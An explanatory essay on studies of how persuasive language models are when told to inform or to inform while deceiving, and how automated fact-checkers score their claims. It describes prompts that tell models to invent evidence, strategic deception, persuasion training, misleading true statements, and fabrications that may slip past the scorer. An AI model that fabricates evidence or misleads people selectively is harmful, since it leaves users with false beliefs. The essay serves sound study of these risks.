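# Accuracy and persuasive power in language models told to inform, or to inform while deceiving

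## What these experiments compare

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can argue for a position in conversation, and over the past few years researchers have measured how much these conversations change people's minds. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which LLMs weakened belief in conspiracy theories, shifted political opinions and persuaded people to accept both true and false answers. Much of what a model writes in these conversations consists of factual claims, such as statistics, research findings and historical examples, and some of these claims are false. This raises the question of whether a model that is allowed to lie persuades better than one that uses only facts. The answer affects how much influence a campaign would lose to less honest rivals by keeping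 its chatbot truthful.

The largest body of evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. Between 4 December 2024 and 12 May 2025, they ran three experiments with 42,357 UK adults who take surveys for pay on Prolific. Some people took part more than once, which brought the total number of participations to 76,977. The experiments used 19 models to argue for stances on 707 political issues. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most advanced at the time. The first experiment mainly compared models of different sizes, the second tested training methods meant to make a model more persuasive, and the third took up questions left over from the first two. In one part of the second experiment, the researchers told a model to make information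 up and found no measurable gain in persuasion.

### The design, and the persuasive effect

These experiments start by measuring what people already think. In Hackenburg and colleagues' version, each participant passes a short writing test, answers questions about age, education and politics, and receives one issue at random. One issue was whether the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing become more expensive. The participant gives three ratings from 0 to 100: how far they support the policy, whether it would be a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reverse the second rating so that 100 always means full agreement with the policy. The participant also explains their view in writing.

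The researchers then assign participants at random, most of them to a treatment group that exchanges text messages with an LLM for two to ten turns. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. An instruction hidden from the participant gives the model a stance to argue for and forbids it to mention that persuasion is the aim. In most conversations the instruction also sets a method, such as storytelling or an appeal to moral values. One version, the information prompt, asks for new facts, evidence and research findings, and was the most persuasive of the eight instructions the researchers compared. In the first and third experiments a small share of participants read a 200-word message from an LLM instead of having a conversation. Most of the control group also chats with a model, but about cats, e-books or the iPhone. Everyone then answers the same three questions again,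 and a debriefing explains what the study was about.

A reader might wonder why the control group is necessary, since the researchers already have a "before" score for each person. The trouble is that answers drift between two askings even when nobody has argued with the person. People reconsider while they write out their reasons, or they just put the slider somewhere else the second time. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the drift should turn up in both and cancel out when one compares them. Hence the definition:

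persuasive effect = mean attitude after the conversation in the treatment group − mean attitude afterwards in the control group

The unit is the percentage point (pp) on the 0–100 scale.

In an invented example, a thousand people talk with a persuading model and another thousand talk with a model about cats. Both groups average 50 beforehand. Afterwards the first group averages 61 and the second 52, so the persuasive effect is 61 − 52 = 9 pp. The first group rose by 11 points, but 2 of those would have come without the persuasion. A third group of a thousand talks with a persuading model that has permission to lie, and ends at 61.5. Its persuasive effect is 9.5 pp, so lying appears to have added 0.5 pp.

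A difference of half a point is hard to distinguish from zero. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points (also invented), the difference between two groups of a thousand has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so chance will often produce a half-point gap in either direction. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by recruiting more people and by adjusting for each person's first score, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. Showing that one persuasive model beats another still takes a much larger experiment than showing that either beats a chat about cats. The average also doesn't show how the change is spread across people. An average of 9 pp could mean that everyone moved 9 points, or that one person in five moved 45 points and the rest didn't move.

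In the third experiment, a written message from GPT-4.5 had a persuasive effect of 6.9 pp, and a conversation with the same model had an effect 3.60 pp larger. In the first experiment, conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 pp more persuasive than the written message. A month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained. The participants were a convenience sample, but weighting the main analyses to match the UK population by age, sex and education did not substantively change the results.

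Other experiments differ from this template in ways that affect comparison. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and then had an LLM argue for or against it. They did not include a control group that had no persuasive conversation, because earlier work with the same set-up had found essentially no change in people who chatted about something unrelated. Their figures are therefore changes from each person's own starting point, and a 12-point change isn't quite the same as a persuasive effect of 12 pp measured against a control group. The participants also began near the middle of the scale, with room to move either way. Jones and colleagues used questions from physics, probability and logic that have a correct answer. Their participants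 chose one of two options, stated their confidence, talked with a model that argued for one of the options, and answered again.

### Four kinds of falsehood

"Lying" is too coarse a word for these conversations, because a model can make false claims with or without an instruction to deceive. Suppose a model argues that a town should keep its 20 mph speed limit. It might write that injuries fell by 40% after the limit came in, when the true figure was 14%, although nobody had asked for anything false. That is an honest error, but only in the sense that the instruction didn't ask for deception. If the operator had told the model to invent evidence, it might instead cite a university study that doesn't exist. Someone checking the claims one by one would mark both as false, and would need to know the instruction to tell them apart.

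Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, draw roughly the same line between incidental falsehoods, which engineers usually call hallucinations, and strategic deception, where a system can produce true output but produces deceptive output when an instruction or a reward favours it. An advantage of this definition is that it doesn't depend on whether an LLM has beliefs or intentions, which is disputed. It's also the most useful sense in which to say that a model lies, since the false content depends on what somebody told or trained the model to do.

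In the town example, the model could also write that road deaths halved in the year after the change. If deaths fell from two to one, the sentence would pass a fact-check but still mislead most readers about how much the limit had achieved. Jones and Bergen mention the selective use of facts as a case where there may be no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation. Accuracy scores based on single claims will tend to miss this selectivity.

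Lastly, the conclusion the model argues for may itself be false, for example that the council brought in the limit as cover for tracking residents' cars. The model could support this with forged minutes, or entirely with true statements, such as that the council installed cameras and held one of its meetings in private. Costello and colleagues therefore rated the truth of the statements and the truth of the conclusion separately. The fact-check classified 91% of their participants' conspiracy theories as false, regardless of the quality of the individual claims the model made for them.

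*Deceptive means* are false or misleading content used to support a position that may itself be reasonable. A *deceptive goal* is the aim of making someone believe something false, whatever content is used to do so. A model can have either without the other. A fabricated study in favour of the speed limit is deceptive means with no deceptive goal. The case for the car-tracking plot that uses only true statements has a deceptive goal and makes no false claim, though the selection of statements misleads.

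Experiments that vary the means of persuasion can give different answers from experiments that vary its goal. Hackenburg and colleagues varied the means. Their models argued about policies on which reasonable people disagree, and because most such questions have real evidence on either side, a model may have little use for invented evidence. Costello and colleagues varied the goal. A model that has to promote a false conspiracy theory will usually have less true material to draw on, so permission to invent could help much more there. A null result in the first setting therefore doesn't show that fabrication would be useless in the second.

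Conversely, if a model spreads a falsehood as effectively as it debunks one, this doesn't by itself show that its invented claims persuaded people. Testing that requires giving the model the same deceptive goal but preventing it from making false claims. Costello and colleagues attempted this in a later experiment by adding a "truth constraint", an instruction to use only accurate information.

### Two rival expectations

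There is a quick argument that lying must help. Someone who may say anything can still say everything that a truthful speaker could, and has further options besides. Write *T* for the set of true messages, *F* for the set of false ones, and *e*(*m*) for the persuasive effect of a message *m*. Then

max *e*(*m*) over *T* ∪ *F* ≥ max *e*(*m*) over *T*

since the best choice from a larger set is at least as good as the best choice from a part of it. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, describe the matching incentive: a communicator does best to pick whatever information is most likely to have the intended effect, true or not. People who lie also risk embarrassment and a damaged reputation, costs that Jones and Bergen point out do not fall on an LLM in the same way.

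The inequality is correct for a persuader that finds the best message, but an actual model doesn't search the whole set. Told to fabricate, it may replace a strong true argument with a weaker invented one and so become less persuasive. The argument also treats *e*(*m*) as fixed. If a listener catches one falsehood and discounts everything that follows, later true messages become less persuasive too.

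The opposing expectation starts from the claim by Sperber and colleagues that humans have a set of cognitive mechanisms, called epistemic vigilance, that guard against misinformation from others. Their reasoning is partly evolutionary. The interests of speakers and listeners rarely coincide exactly, so listeners who believed everything would be open to exploitation, perhaps so much that listening would no longer benefit them. Yet people communicate all the time, which suggests that they calibrate their trust well enough for both sides to gain. Listeners assess whether the speaker is competent and honest, and they check whether the content is coherent with what they already believe.

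Experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert provide contrary evidence. People read statements such as "A Monishna is a star", supposedly about words in the Hopi language, each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When something distracted them during the signal, they later tended to remember the false statements as true, suggesting that they believed first and needed a further step to doubt. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to spend effort on a sentence about a Monishna because its falsehood had no consequences for them. They cite a later experiment in which the automatic acceptance disappeared for statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father". On this view, people are more vigilant when the stakes are higher. It is unclear how high the stakes feel to a paid survey participant chatting about housing policy.

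Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who helped write the paper, propose that people use reasoning mainly to convince others and to judge when they should be convinced themselves. A speaker who expects distrust can offer reasons, which the listener can weigh without having to trust the speaker's conclusion. Costello and colleagues use this theory to predict that LLMs should have an advantage when they argue for the truth, provided that people respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones and that true claims have more and better evidence behind them.

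The second "if" is the weak point. People who are vigilant in this way favor arguments that look strong, which helps the truth only as long as false arguments look weaker. A listener can notice that a conclusion doesn't follow, but in the middle of a conversation most people have to take it on trust that a cited study exists. An LLM can make up a study with a plausible sample size and date as easily as it can cite a real one. Vigilance towards the source doesn't help much either, because in most of these experiments the participant meets an anonymous model once and has no track record to judge it by. Costello and colleagues therefore also allow for a middle outcome, in which claims that only sound like facts persuade about as well as real facts.

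The model itself might also give truth an advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models were more persuasive when they defended positions that matched what the paper calls their prior beliefs. In pairwise comparisons, however, arguments against those beliefs tended to get higher quality ratings, and the paper treats its results as preliminary. Among human listeners, Jones and colleagues found an advantage for true answers only when participants were already very confident in their own answers, which is when checking a claim against existing beliefs would help most.

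## How the accuracy of a persuasive conversation is measured

To find out whether false claims persuade as well as true ones, researchers have to know which claims are false. Chatbots produce claims faster than people can check them by hand. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) cites an estimate that more than 400 fact-checking organisations worldwide complete about 110,000 checks a year. The models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested made 466,769 fact-checkable claims, which would take all of those organisations over four years to check at that rate. The researchers therefore used one version of GPT-4o to find the claims and another to rate them, and hired two professional fact-checkers to test the procedure on a small sample.

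### From a message to a percentage

Suppose a model is arguing for the 20 mph speed limit in an invented town called Ashcombe. It writes: "Nobody wants to see a child hurt on the way to school. Since Ashcombe brought in its 20 mph limit in 2022, injuries on its roads have fallen by 40%. A county council survey found that 61% of residents want to keep the limit, which adds only 45 seconds to the average journey."

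GPT-4o first turns the message into a list of claims, three in this case. Its instructions exclude anything obvious or widely known, so the sentence about children should produce no claim. Each claim also has to make sense to someone who hasn't seen the conversation, so it must keep the place, the date, the source and any qualification. The last part of the message would become something like "The 20 mph limit that Ashcombe, England, introduced in 2022 adds 45 seconds to the average journey there."

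*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) sets out a similar standard. If the original text is true, every extracted claim must also be true, and each claim must keep the meaning it had in context. If the model wrote that injuries "may have fallen by up to 40%" and the list of claims said that they fell by 40%, the model would get the blame for an error introduced during extraction.

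Each claim then goes separately to gpt-4o-search-preview, a version of GPT-4o that can search the web (from here on, "the scorer"). The scorer receives the claim without the conversation and returns a whole number from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), a short explanation and links to its sources. In the Ashcombe example, suppose that injuries really fell by 14%, that the survey exists and found what the model wrote, and that the limit adds 50 seconds to a journey. The scorer might rate the three claims 20, 95 and 80. Two of the three ratings are above 50, so the message is 67% accurate, and its mean rating is 65.

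Hackenburg and colleagues do this for every message in a conversation and calculate the share of the conversation's claims that scored above 50. They then average these shares over a model's conversations to get a figure for that model. Across all three experiments, the mean rating was 77 out of 100 and 81% of claims scored above 50.

A mean rating and a share above 50 can rank the same two conversations in opposite orders, as in this invented example:

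| Conversation | Ratings of its five claims | Mean rating | Share above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerates throughout | 55, 60, 60, 60, 65 | 60 | 100% |
| Four solid facts and one fabrication | 100, 100, 100, 100, 10 | 82 | 80% |

Every claim in the first conversation is overstated, but all of them are rated above 50, so the conversation gets a perfect score on that measure. The second conversation has a much higher mean rating, even though it includes a made-up claim. The share of claims above 50 also doesn't reflect how wrong a claim is, since ratings of 50 and 0 both count as inaccurate.

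In the real data, the two measures mostly agree about which models are more accurate, but the models differ more on the measure that uses the cutoff. In the first experiment, Qwen1.5-0.5B, the smallest model, had a mean rating of 47, and 40% of its claims scored above 50. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a mean rating of 81, and 85% of its claims scored above 50. The gap between the two models is about 33 points in mean rating and 45 percentage points in the share of claims above 50. Hackenburg and colleagues repeated their accuracy analyses with the mean rating and reached substantively the same conclusions, so their main findings don't depend on the cutoff.

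Measured accuracy also depends on whether it is averaged over conversations or over claims. Suppose one conversation has two claims, both accurate, and another has twenty claims, ten of them accurate. The average of the two conversations' shares is (100% + 50%) / 2 = 75%, but only 12 of the 22 claims, or 55%, are accurate. The two figures differ when longer lists of facts contain proportionally more errors, as they tend to under the information prompt.

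Conversations with no claims get no accuracy score, because the score is a share of the claims made. When the researchers compared two versions of GPT-4o in the third experiment, they had claim counts for about 10,660 conversations but accuracy scores for only about 7,900. The other quarter or so presumably contained no claims.

The missing quarter is unlikely to be random. A model that tells stories or draws out the participant's own views can go a whole chat without making a checkable claim, while a model told to supply facts rarely will. The accuracy of a storytelling prompt therefore describes only the conversations in which some factual claims came up. As a measure of how often people encounter falsehoods, this makes the storytelling model look worse than it is, because the omitted conversations contain no factual claims and therefore no false ones.

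The number of claims and the share that are accurate also depend on how the text is split into claims. *Molecular Facts* (2024) discusses the sentence "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986", which could be one claim, or three about the medal, the event and the date. If only the date is wrong, the sentence is 0% accurate as one claim and 67% accurate as three. The same paper cites a comparison in which the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 32.9, depending on the splitting method.

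*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes the evidence for splitting statements into smaller claims as mixed, because splitting can improve accuracy but also introduces noise. Leaving claims whole can also cause errors, and *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that its own system repeatedly accepted statements with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them. Hackenburg and colleagues asked GPT-4o for claims "in their most complete form", which favours long ones, so a false detail could go unnoticed in a mostly true claim. Comparisons between prompts are more reliable than the absolute accuracy figures, because the instructions for extracting claims were the same in every condition.

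### Comparison with human fact-checkers

To test the procedure, Hackenburg and colleagues took 198 messages from the first experiment and gave them to two professional fact-checkers, whom they had found through the KSJ fact-checking project and the freelance marketplace Upwork. Both counted the claims in each message and rated their accuracy from 0 to 100. The researchers then calculated how closely these figures tracked GPT-4o's counts and the scorer's ratings. They used correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 when they are unrelated:

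| Comparison | Number of claims | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Checker A with the language model | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Checker B with the language model | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Average of both checkers with the language model | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Checker A with checker B | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The two professional checkers agreed with each other on accuracy slightly less than either agreed with the scorer. Rating claims from 0 to 100 is evidently hard for people too, and no scorer could match both checkers perfectly when they disagreed with each other. With only two checkers, there is no way to tell which was closer to the truth.

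The headline figure of 0.84 comes from comparing the scorer with the average of the two checkers. Averaging usually raises a correlation because some of each person's individual errors cancel out. If the two checkers' ratings are about equally spread out, the expected result is

(*r*(A, scorer) + *r*(B, scorer)) / √(2 + 2 × *r*(A, B)) = (0.69 + 0.84) / √(2 + 2 × 0.67) ≈ 0.84

which matches the reported figure. The plain average of the two individual correlations is lower, at about 0.77.

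A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that the scorer puts claims on the right side of the cutoff. Suppose the checkers rate four items 20, 35, 45 and 70, and the scorer rates each one 20 points higher, at 40, 55, 65 and 90. The correlation is 1, but the checkers put only one item above 50 while the scorer puts three there. Hackenburg and colleagues report correlations for whole messages, which don't show how often the scorer and the checkers would agree that a particular claim is accurate.

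The scorer's correlation would probably also have been lower on a random sample of messages. The researchers picked messages whose average ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 100, which is a sensible way to test the whole scale. But most claims in ordinary conversations get high ratings, and it is harder to tell an 80 from a 90 than a 10 from a 90.

A more serious gap is that all 198 messages came from one model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, under ordinary prompts. None came from a model told to make things up. The researchers only added the deceptive-information prompt, which tells the model to persuade with information and to invent it where that would persuade better, in the second experiment. The validation therefore doesn't show how well the scorer handles deliberate fabrications.

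Whether this matters depends on the kind of error. Let *t* be the true share of accurate claims, *d* the share of false claims that the scorer catches, and *w* the share of true claims that it wrongly rejects. Then

measured accuracy = *t*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *t*)(1 − *d*)

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the scorer catches 80% of false claims and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. If 75% of the claims made under an information prompt are accurate, their measured accuracy would be 72.5%. If 60% of the claims made under a deceptive prompt are accurate, their measured accuracy would be 62%. The measured gap would be 10.5 points instead of the true 15, but the information prompt would still score higher.

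If deliberate fabrications were harder to catch, and the scorer spotted only half of the false claims made under the deceptive prompt, that prompt's measured accuracy would rise to 74%, slightly above the honest prompt's. The error could also run the other way. A study that doesn't exist leaves no trace online, so the scorer might find it easier to reject than an ordinary exaggeration. The scorer has to give a number even to a claim it can't trace, because its instructions don't let it answer that the evidence is insufficient. Until someone checks a sample of deliberately deceptive messages by hand, the measured difference in accuracy between the two prompts is less certain than its margin of error suggests.

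### Language models as fact-checkers

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American organisation PolitiFact had already checked. One was gpt-4o-search-preview (March 2025 version), the model that Hackenburg and colleagues began using as their scorer in April 2025.

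The models had to reproduce PolitiFact's verdicts, which run over six labels from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They could also answer that they didn't have enough information. DeVerna and colleagues measured success with a score called macro F1. For a label such as "Half true", precision is the share of the model's "Half true" verdicts that match PolitiFact's, and recall is the share of PolitiFact's "Half true" verdicts that the model finds. The F1 score of the label is

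F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and macro F1 is the plain average over the six labels. A perfect fact-checker would score 1.

Standard models without web search scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Models that reason at length before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, which would put the search version between 0.6 and 0.8. But the Gemini models that DeVerna and colleagues tested did worse with search than without it, and rarely cited web pages.

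These results support the choice of a scorer that can search, but they may overstate how well it does on chatbot claims. In 46% of its checks, the GPT-4o search model linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim, so the answer was already on the web. Most claims that a model makes in a private conversation, such as the average journey time in Ashcombe, have no published fact-check. However, the PolitiFact test is harder in one way, because the scorer has to reproduce six labels rather than decide whether a claim deserves more than 50 out of 100. A scorer that confuses "True" with "Mostly true" loses marks on that test, but the claim would normally count as accurate either way.

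DeVerna and colleagues also gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles relevant to each claim. This raised the score of the GPT-4o search model by a further 0.16, and the best result for plain GPT-4o was 0.90. They conclude that models mainly lack the right information and can reach the correct verdict once they have it. These results are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because each summary included PolitiFact's verdict. For 98% of claims, the first six summaries the system retrieved included the correct one, so a model could often do well by copying its verdict.

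OpenAI's search models also tended to cite sources that were credible but, judging by who shared them on Twitter, left-leaning. This held when the researchers excluded PolitiFact. If the scorer relies on similar sources, it could score claims for conservative policies more harshly than claims for liberal ones. Such a bias could shift the overall accuracy figure, but it should largely cancel out in comparisons between prompts, because Hackenburg and colleagues used a politically balanced set of issues and assigned them at random.

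Some claims can be checked more strictly. *SoK* describes VeriFin, a system that checks financial claims against filed data using a program that tests whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold together. In a test, VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison systems accepted between 6 and 92. This method works when a claim is about numbers and the relevant numbers have been filed. Most claims in a conversation about housing or immigration policy have no such record.

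### True statements that mislead

Even a perfect scorer would miss much of what can mislead people. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) defines misleading content as factually correct content with an implied meaning that is false or unsupported. Its example is a sentence about John and Marilyn's fight and their break-up. Readers will tend to assume that the fight led to the break-up. If John had decided to leave before the fight, the sentence fits the facts but gives readers the wrong idea.

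A model that argues for one side can do this in many ways, the simplest of which is to leave things out. Suppose that of ten studies on speed limits like Ashcombe's, three found fewer injuries and seven found no change. A model that cites only the three makes three true claims and gets the top score for each. The other seven studies don't affect the score, because GPT-4o can only extract claims that appear in the text. The information prompt encourages this selection by telling the model to "lead with the most compelling evidence". Advocates normally select evidence this way too, but there is usually somebody arguing the other side.

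A single sentence can also leave out context, as when a model writes that road deaths halved but doesn't mention that they fell from two to one. A careful scorer might look up the figures and lower the claim's score, but it is instructed to rate the claim's veracity, and the claim is true.

Splitting text into separate claims can also remove a misleading connection between them. A model might write, "The council lowered the limit in March. By June, injuries had fallen by a third." Each sentence may be accurate, but together they suggest that the limit caused the fall. That suggestion may be false if the council also closed the town's most dangerous junction in April. The scorer never sees the two claims together. *SoK* warns that splitting a text may preserve the truth of its statements but lose what they imply.

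An invented source for a true statement causes a different scoring problem. Suppose a model writes that "a 2021 study of 14,000 drivers found that cars take longer to stop at higher speeds", and no such study exists. The extraction instructions keep the source as part of the claim, but the scorer has no rule for dividing the marks between the statement and its source. A web search will readily confirm the statement about stopping distances. If the scorer gives the claim 70, it counts as accurate even though the study is fabricated. The reader is left with a true belief about cars but a false one about where the evidence comes from and how strong it is.

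The best evidence that true but misleading content matters in practice comes from social media. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, combined crowdsourcing, machine learning and lab experiments with 18,725 participants to estimate how 13,206 vaccine-related links affected people's intentions to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Fact-checkers working with Facebook had flagged some of the linked stories as false. Others were accurate but could still discourage vaccination, such as a report about a young, healthy person who died after getting the vaccine.

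Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* quotes the main result, that the flagged misinformation was "46 times less impactful than the unflagged content that nonetheless encouraged vaccine skepticism". Impact combines how many people saw something with how much it influenced those who did. According to MIT Sloan (2024), the unflagged content was less persuasive than the flagged misinformation, but far more people saw it. In an invented example, a false story that lowers vaccination intentions by 2 points among a million viewers has a total effect of 2 million points. A misleading true story that lowers them by only 0.5 points among 100 million viewers has a total effect of 50 million points, or 25 times as much.

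The figure of 46 therefore doesn't show that misleading truths persuade better than lies. In the chatbot experiments, researchers decide who talks to which model, so reach doesn't affect the comparison. The effect per viewer is still relevant, and it was stronger for the flagged falsehoods. This seems to suggest that lying can add persuasive power, but it isn't a clean test, because a story about microchips in a vaccine and a story about one death after vaccination differ in what they allege as well as in whether they are true.

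In its summary of the research, VaccineNation reports that the best predictor of how much a story put people off vaccination was how strongly it implied that vaccines carry health risks. Accurate stories can imply this too, and a factual accuracy rating doesn't measure it. A chatbot that makes only true claims could therefore score 100% and still leave people with a badly mistaken view of the risks. It would also be easier to deploy widely than one that lies, because fact-checkers would have no false claims to flag.

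### Testing beliefs instead of claims

Researchers could instead measure what people believe after the conversation. In the Ashcombe case, they could ask participants how many deaths a year the speed limit has prevented. Someone who has read that deaths halved might answer fifty, when the true figure is at most one. The claim would be scored as fully accurate, but the belief test would detect the error. Conversely, if a model invents a study and the reader doesn't believe it, the accuracy score falls even though the reader hasn't formed a false belief.

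Jones and colleagues come close to such a test by using questions with a correct answer. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they believed particular claims, but they did ask how far people agreed with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot". They used this rating mainly to check their claim counts, because a model's writing style might have swayed both GPT-4o and the human fact-checkers when they counted claims. The counts had shown that persuasion tended to rise with information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers repeated this analysis with the rating in place of the counts, the results were substantively the same. That makes the link between information and persuasion more credible, but it doesn't show whether people learned anything true, since a participant who has read made-up statistics may also feel that they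 learned a lot.

Belief tests also have problems. Researchers have to choose the questions, and they can't know in advance what a model will bring up in each of thousands of conversations. They could draw the questions from the conversation itself, for example from two of the extracted claims and one conclusion that the model implied but never stated. Someone would still have to establish the correct answers. A control group would also have to answer the same questions, because many people held mistaken beliefs about the subject before they talked to the chatbot. Many of the most important beliefs about political issues, such as whether a policy would do more good than harm, have no agreed correct answer.

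## Why accuracy falls when a model is told only to inform

The information prompt asks a model for new facts, evidence and research findings, without asking it to make anything up. Conversations that contain more of this material tend to persuade more. Yet when Hackenburg and colleagues used this prompt, a larger share of the models' claims scored as inaccurate. The prompt must have caused the fall in accuracy, since the researchers assigned prompts at random. How it did so is harder to establish, partly because accuracy fell far more in some models than in others.

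### Accuracy with and without the information prompt

In each cell of this table, the figure before the arrow is for the other seven prompts combined and the figure after it is for the information prompt.

| Experiment and model | Claims per conversation | Accuracy | Persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second: GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.8 → 11.6 | 82% → 73% | 8.2 → 9.9 |
| Second: GPT-4.5 | 8.0 → 21.2 | 70% → 56% | 11.0 → 14.7 |
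| Third: GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| Third: GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| Third: GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| Third: Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

Accuracy fell in every row. It fell least for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, by about 9 points in the second experiment and 5 in the third. It fell by 16 points for the March 2025 version and by 28 for Grok-3, leaving fewer than half of Grok-3's claims with scores above 50.

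It's safer to compare models within one experiment than between the second and third. The August version of GPT-4o scored 7 to 11 points higher in the third experiment than in the second, and GPT-4.5 scored 12 to 16 points higher, although both experiments used the same 697 issues. Something other than the model, perhaps the scoring, must have affected the results.

The last column gives an early reason to doubt that the false claims made the models more persuasive. If they had, we would expect Grok-3 to gain the most from the information prompt, because its accuracy fell the most. It gained 2.8 pp, while GPT-4.5 gained 5.0 pp in the same experiment with a much smaller loss of accuracy. Four models that differ in many other ways are too few to be conclusive, but they do show that a large loss of accuracy doesn't guarantee a large gain in persuasion.

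### How many true and false claims people read

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive a model could be if it combined the best model, prompt, training method and use of personal data. They fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict how far attitudes would move under each combination. They then took the 500 conversations with the highest predictions and measured how persuasive these had actually been. Each conversation's prediction came only from trees fitted to other conversations, so a lucky result could not make that conversation more likely to be selected.

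The persuasive effect was 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp for the average conversation. Among participants who had disagreed with the stance beforehand, it was 26.1 pp, compared with 15.2 pp. The models made 22.5 claims per conversation in the selected group, of which 30% were inaccurate. The averages were 5.6 claims and 16%. Multiplying these figures gives a rough count of the true and false claims that a participant read:

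| | Average conversation | Most persuasive conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| False claims | 5.6 × 0.16 ≈ 0.9 | 22.5 × 0.30 ≈ 6.8 |
| True claims | 5.6 × 0.84 ≈ 4.7 | 22.5 × 0.70 ≈ 15.8 |

People in the most persuasive conversations read more than three times as many true claims (about eleven more) and over seven times as many false ones (about six more). Greater persuasion therefore comes with a lower proportion of true claims, even though the number of true claims rises. Participants usually have no way of telling which claims are true.

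Multiplying averages is only approximate. If the conversations with more claims are also less accurate, the table understates the number of false claims.

The same arithmetic gives an idea of how accurate the *additional* claims were when a model switched to the information prompt. If *N*₀ and *a*₀ are the number of claims and their accuracy under the other prompts, and *N*₁ and *a*₁ are the same figures under the information prompt, then

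accuracy of the additional claims ≈ (*N*₁*a*₁ − *N*₀*a*₀) / (*N*₁ − *N*₀)

For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the estimated accuracy of the claims added under the information prompt is (27.8 × 0.62 − 9.4 × 0.78) / (27.8 − 9.4), or about 54%. In the same experiment, the estimate is about 83% for the August 2024 version, 66% for GPT-4.5 and 28% for Grok-3. The formula treats the prompt as adding claims to an otherwise unchanged conversation, but the prompt changes the whole conversation. Still, the differences between models are very large. Grok-3 made about 22 more claims under the information prompt, and about 16 of them were false by this estimate.

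### Training a model to persuade

Post-training, like prompting, can make a model more persuasive. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried two kinds of persuasion post-training on open Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

One method used a reward model, a second model that scores replies. The researchers took 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, cut each one off at different points, and trained a version of GPT-4o to predict from the conversation so far how far the participant's attitude would move by the end. During the second experiment, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This method leaves the persuading model itself unchanged. Accuracy does not directly affect the selection, because the reward model learned from participants' reactions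 and not from any check of the claims.

The other method was supervised fine-tuning, in which the persuading model itself learns to imitate examples. To find good examples, the researchers dropped all conversations with the weakest persuaders from the first experiment. For the rest, they predicted each participant's final attitude from the issue, the participant's starting attitude and traits such as age and politics. They kept the quarter of conversations in which people had moved furthest beyond the prediction, and trained the Llama models on about 9,000 of these.

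The two methods had opposite effects on accuracy:

| Method | Persuasive effect | Claims per conversation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection by reward model | +2.32 pp | +1.15 | −2.22 points |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive dialogues | +0.26 pp (not significant) | +0.42 | +4.89 points |

Selection by the reward model raised the smaller Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 to 9 percentage points. This put the model, which is small enough to run on a laptop, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

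The fine-tuning result is more surprising, because the examples were chosen for persuasiveness and the model became more accurate instead. A likely reason is that many of the examples came from GPT-4o, which was more accurate than either Llama model. Judging by the sample sizes, it produced roughly three-quarters of the conversations that the researchers chose from. By copying GPT-4o, the Llama models may have picked up its habits about which facts to mention and how cautiously to state them.

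However, the researchers gave the eight strategy prompts, including the information prompt, only to the Llama models they had not fine-tuned, so some of the fine-tuned models' gain in accuracy could come from the absence of those prompts. The absence of the information prompt probably explains only a small part of the gain, because the larger Llama was about 75% accurate under that prompt and 77% accurate over all eight, and only one in eight of the conversations used it.

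### Is there a fixed trade-off?

Fine-tuning made the models more accurate with at most a very small loss of persuasiveness (the 95% confidence interval for its persuasive effect runs from −0.17 to +0.69 pp). This suggests that more persuasion doesn't always lower accuracy. The fine-tuned models also made slightly more claims than the others, so making more claims doesn't have to lower accuracy either.

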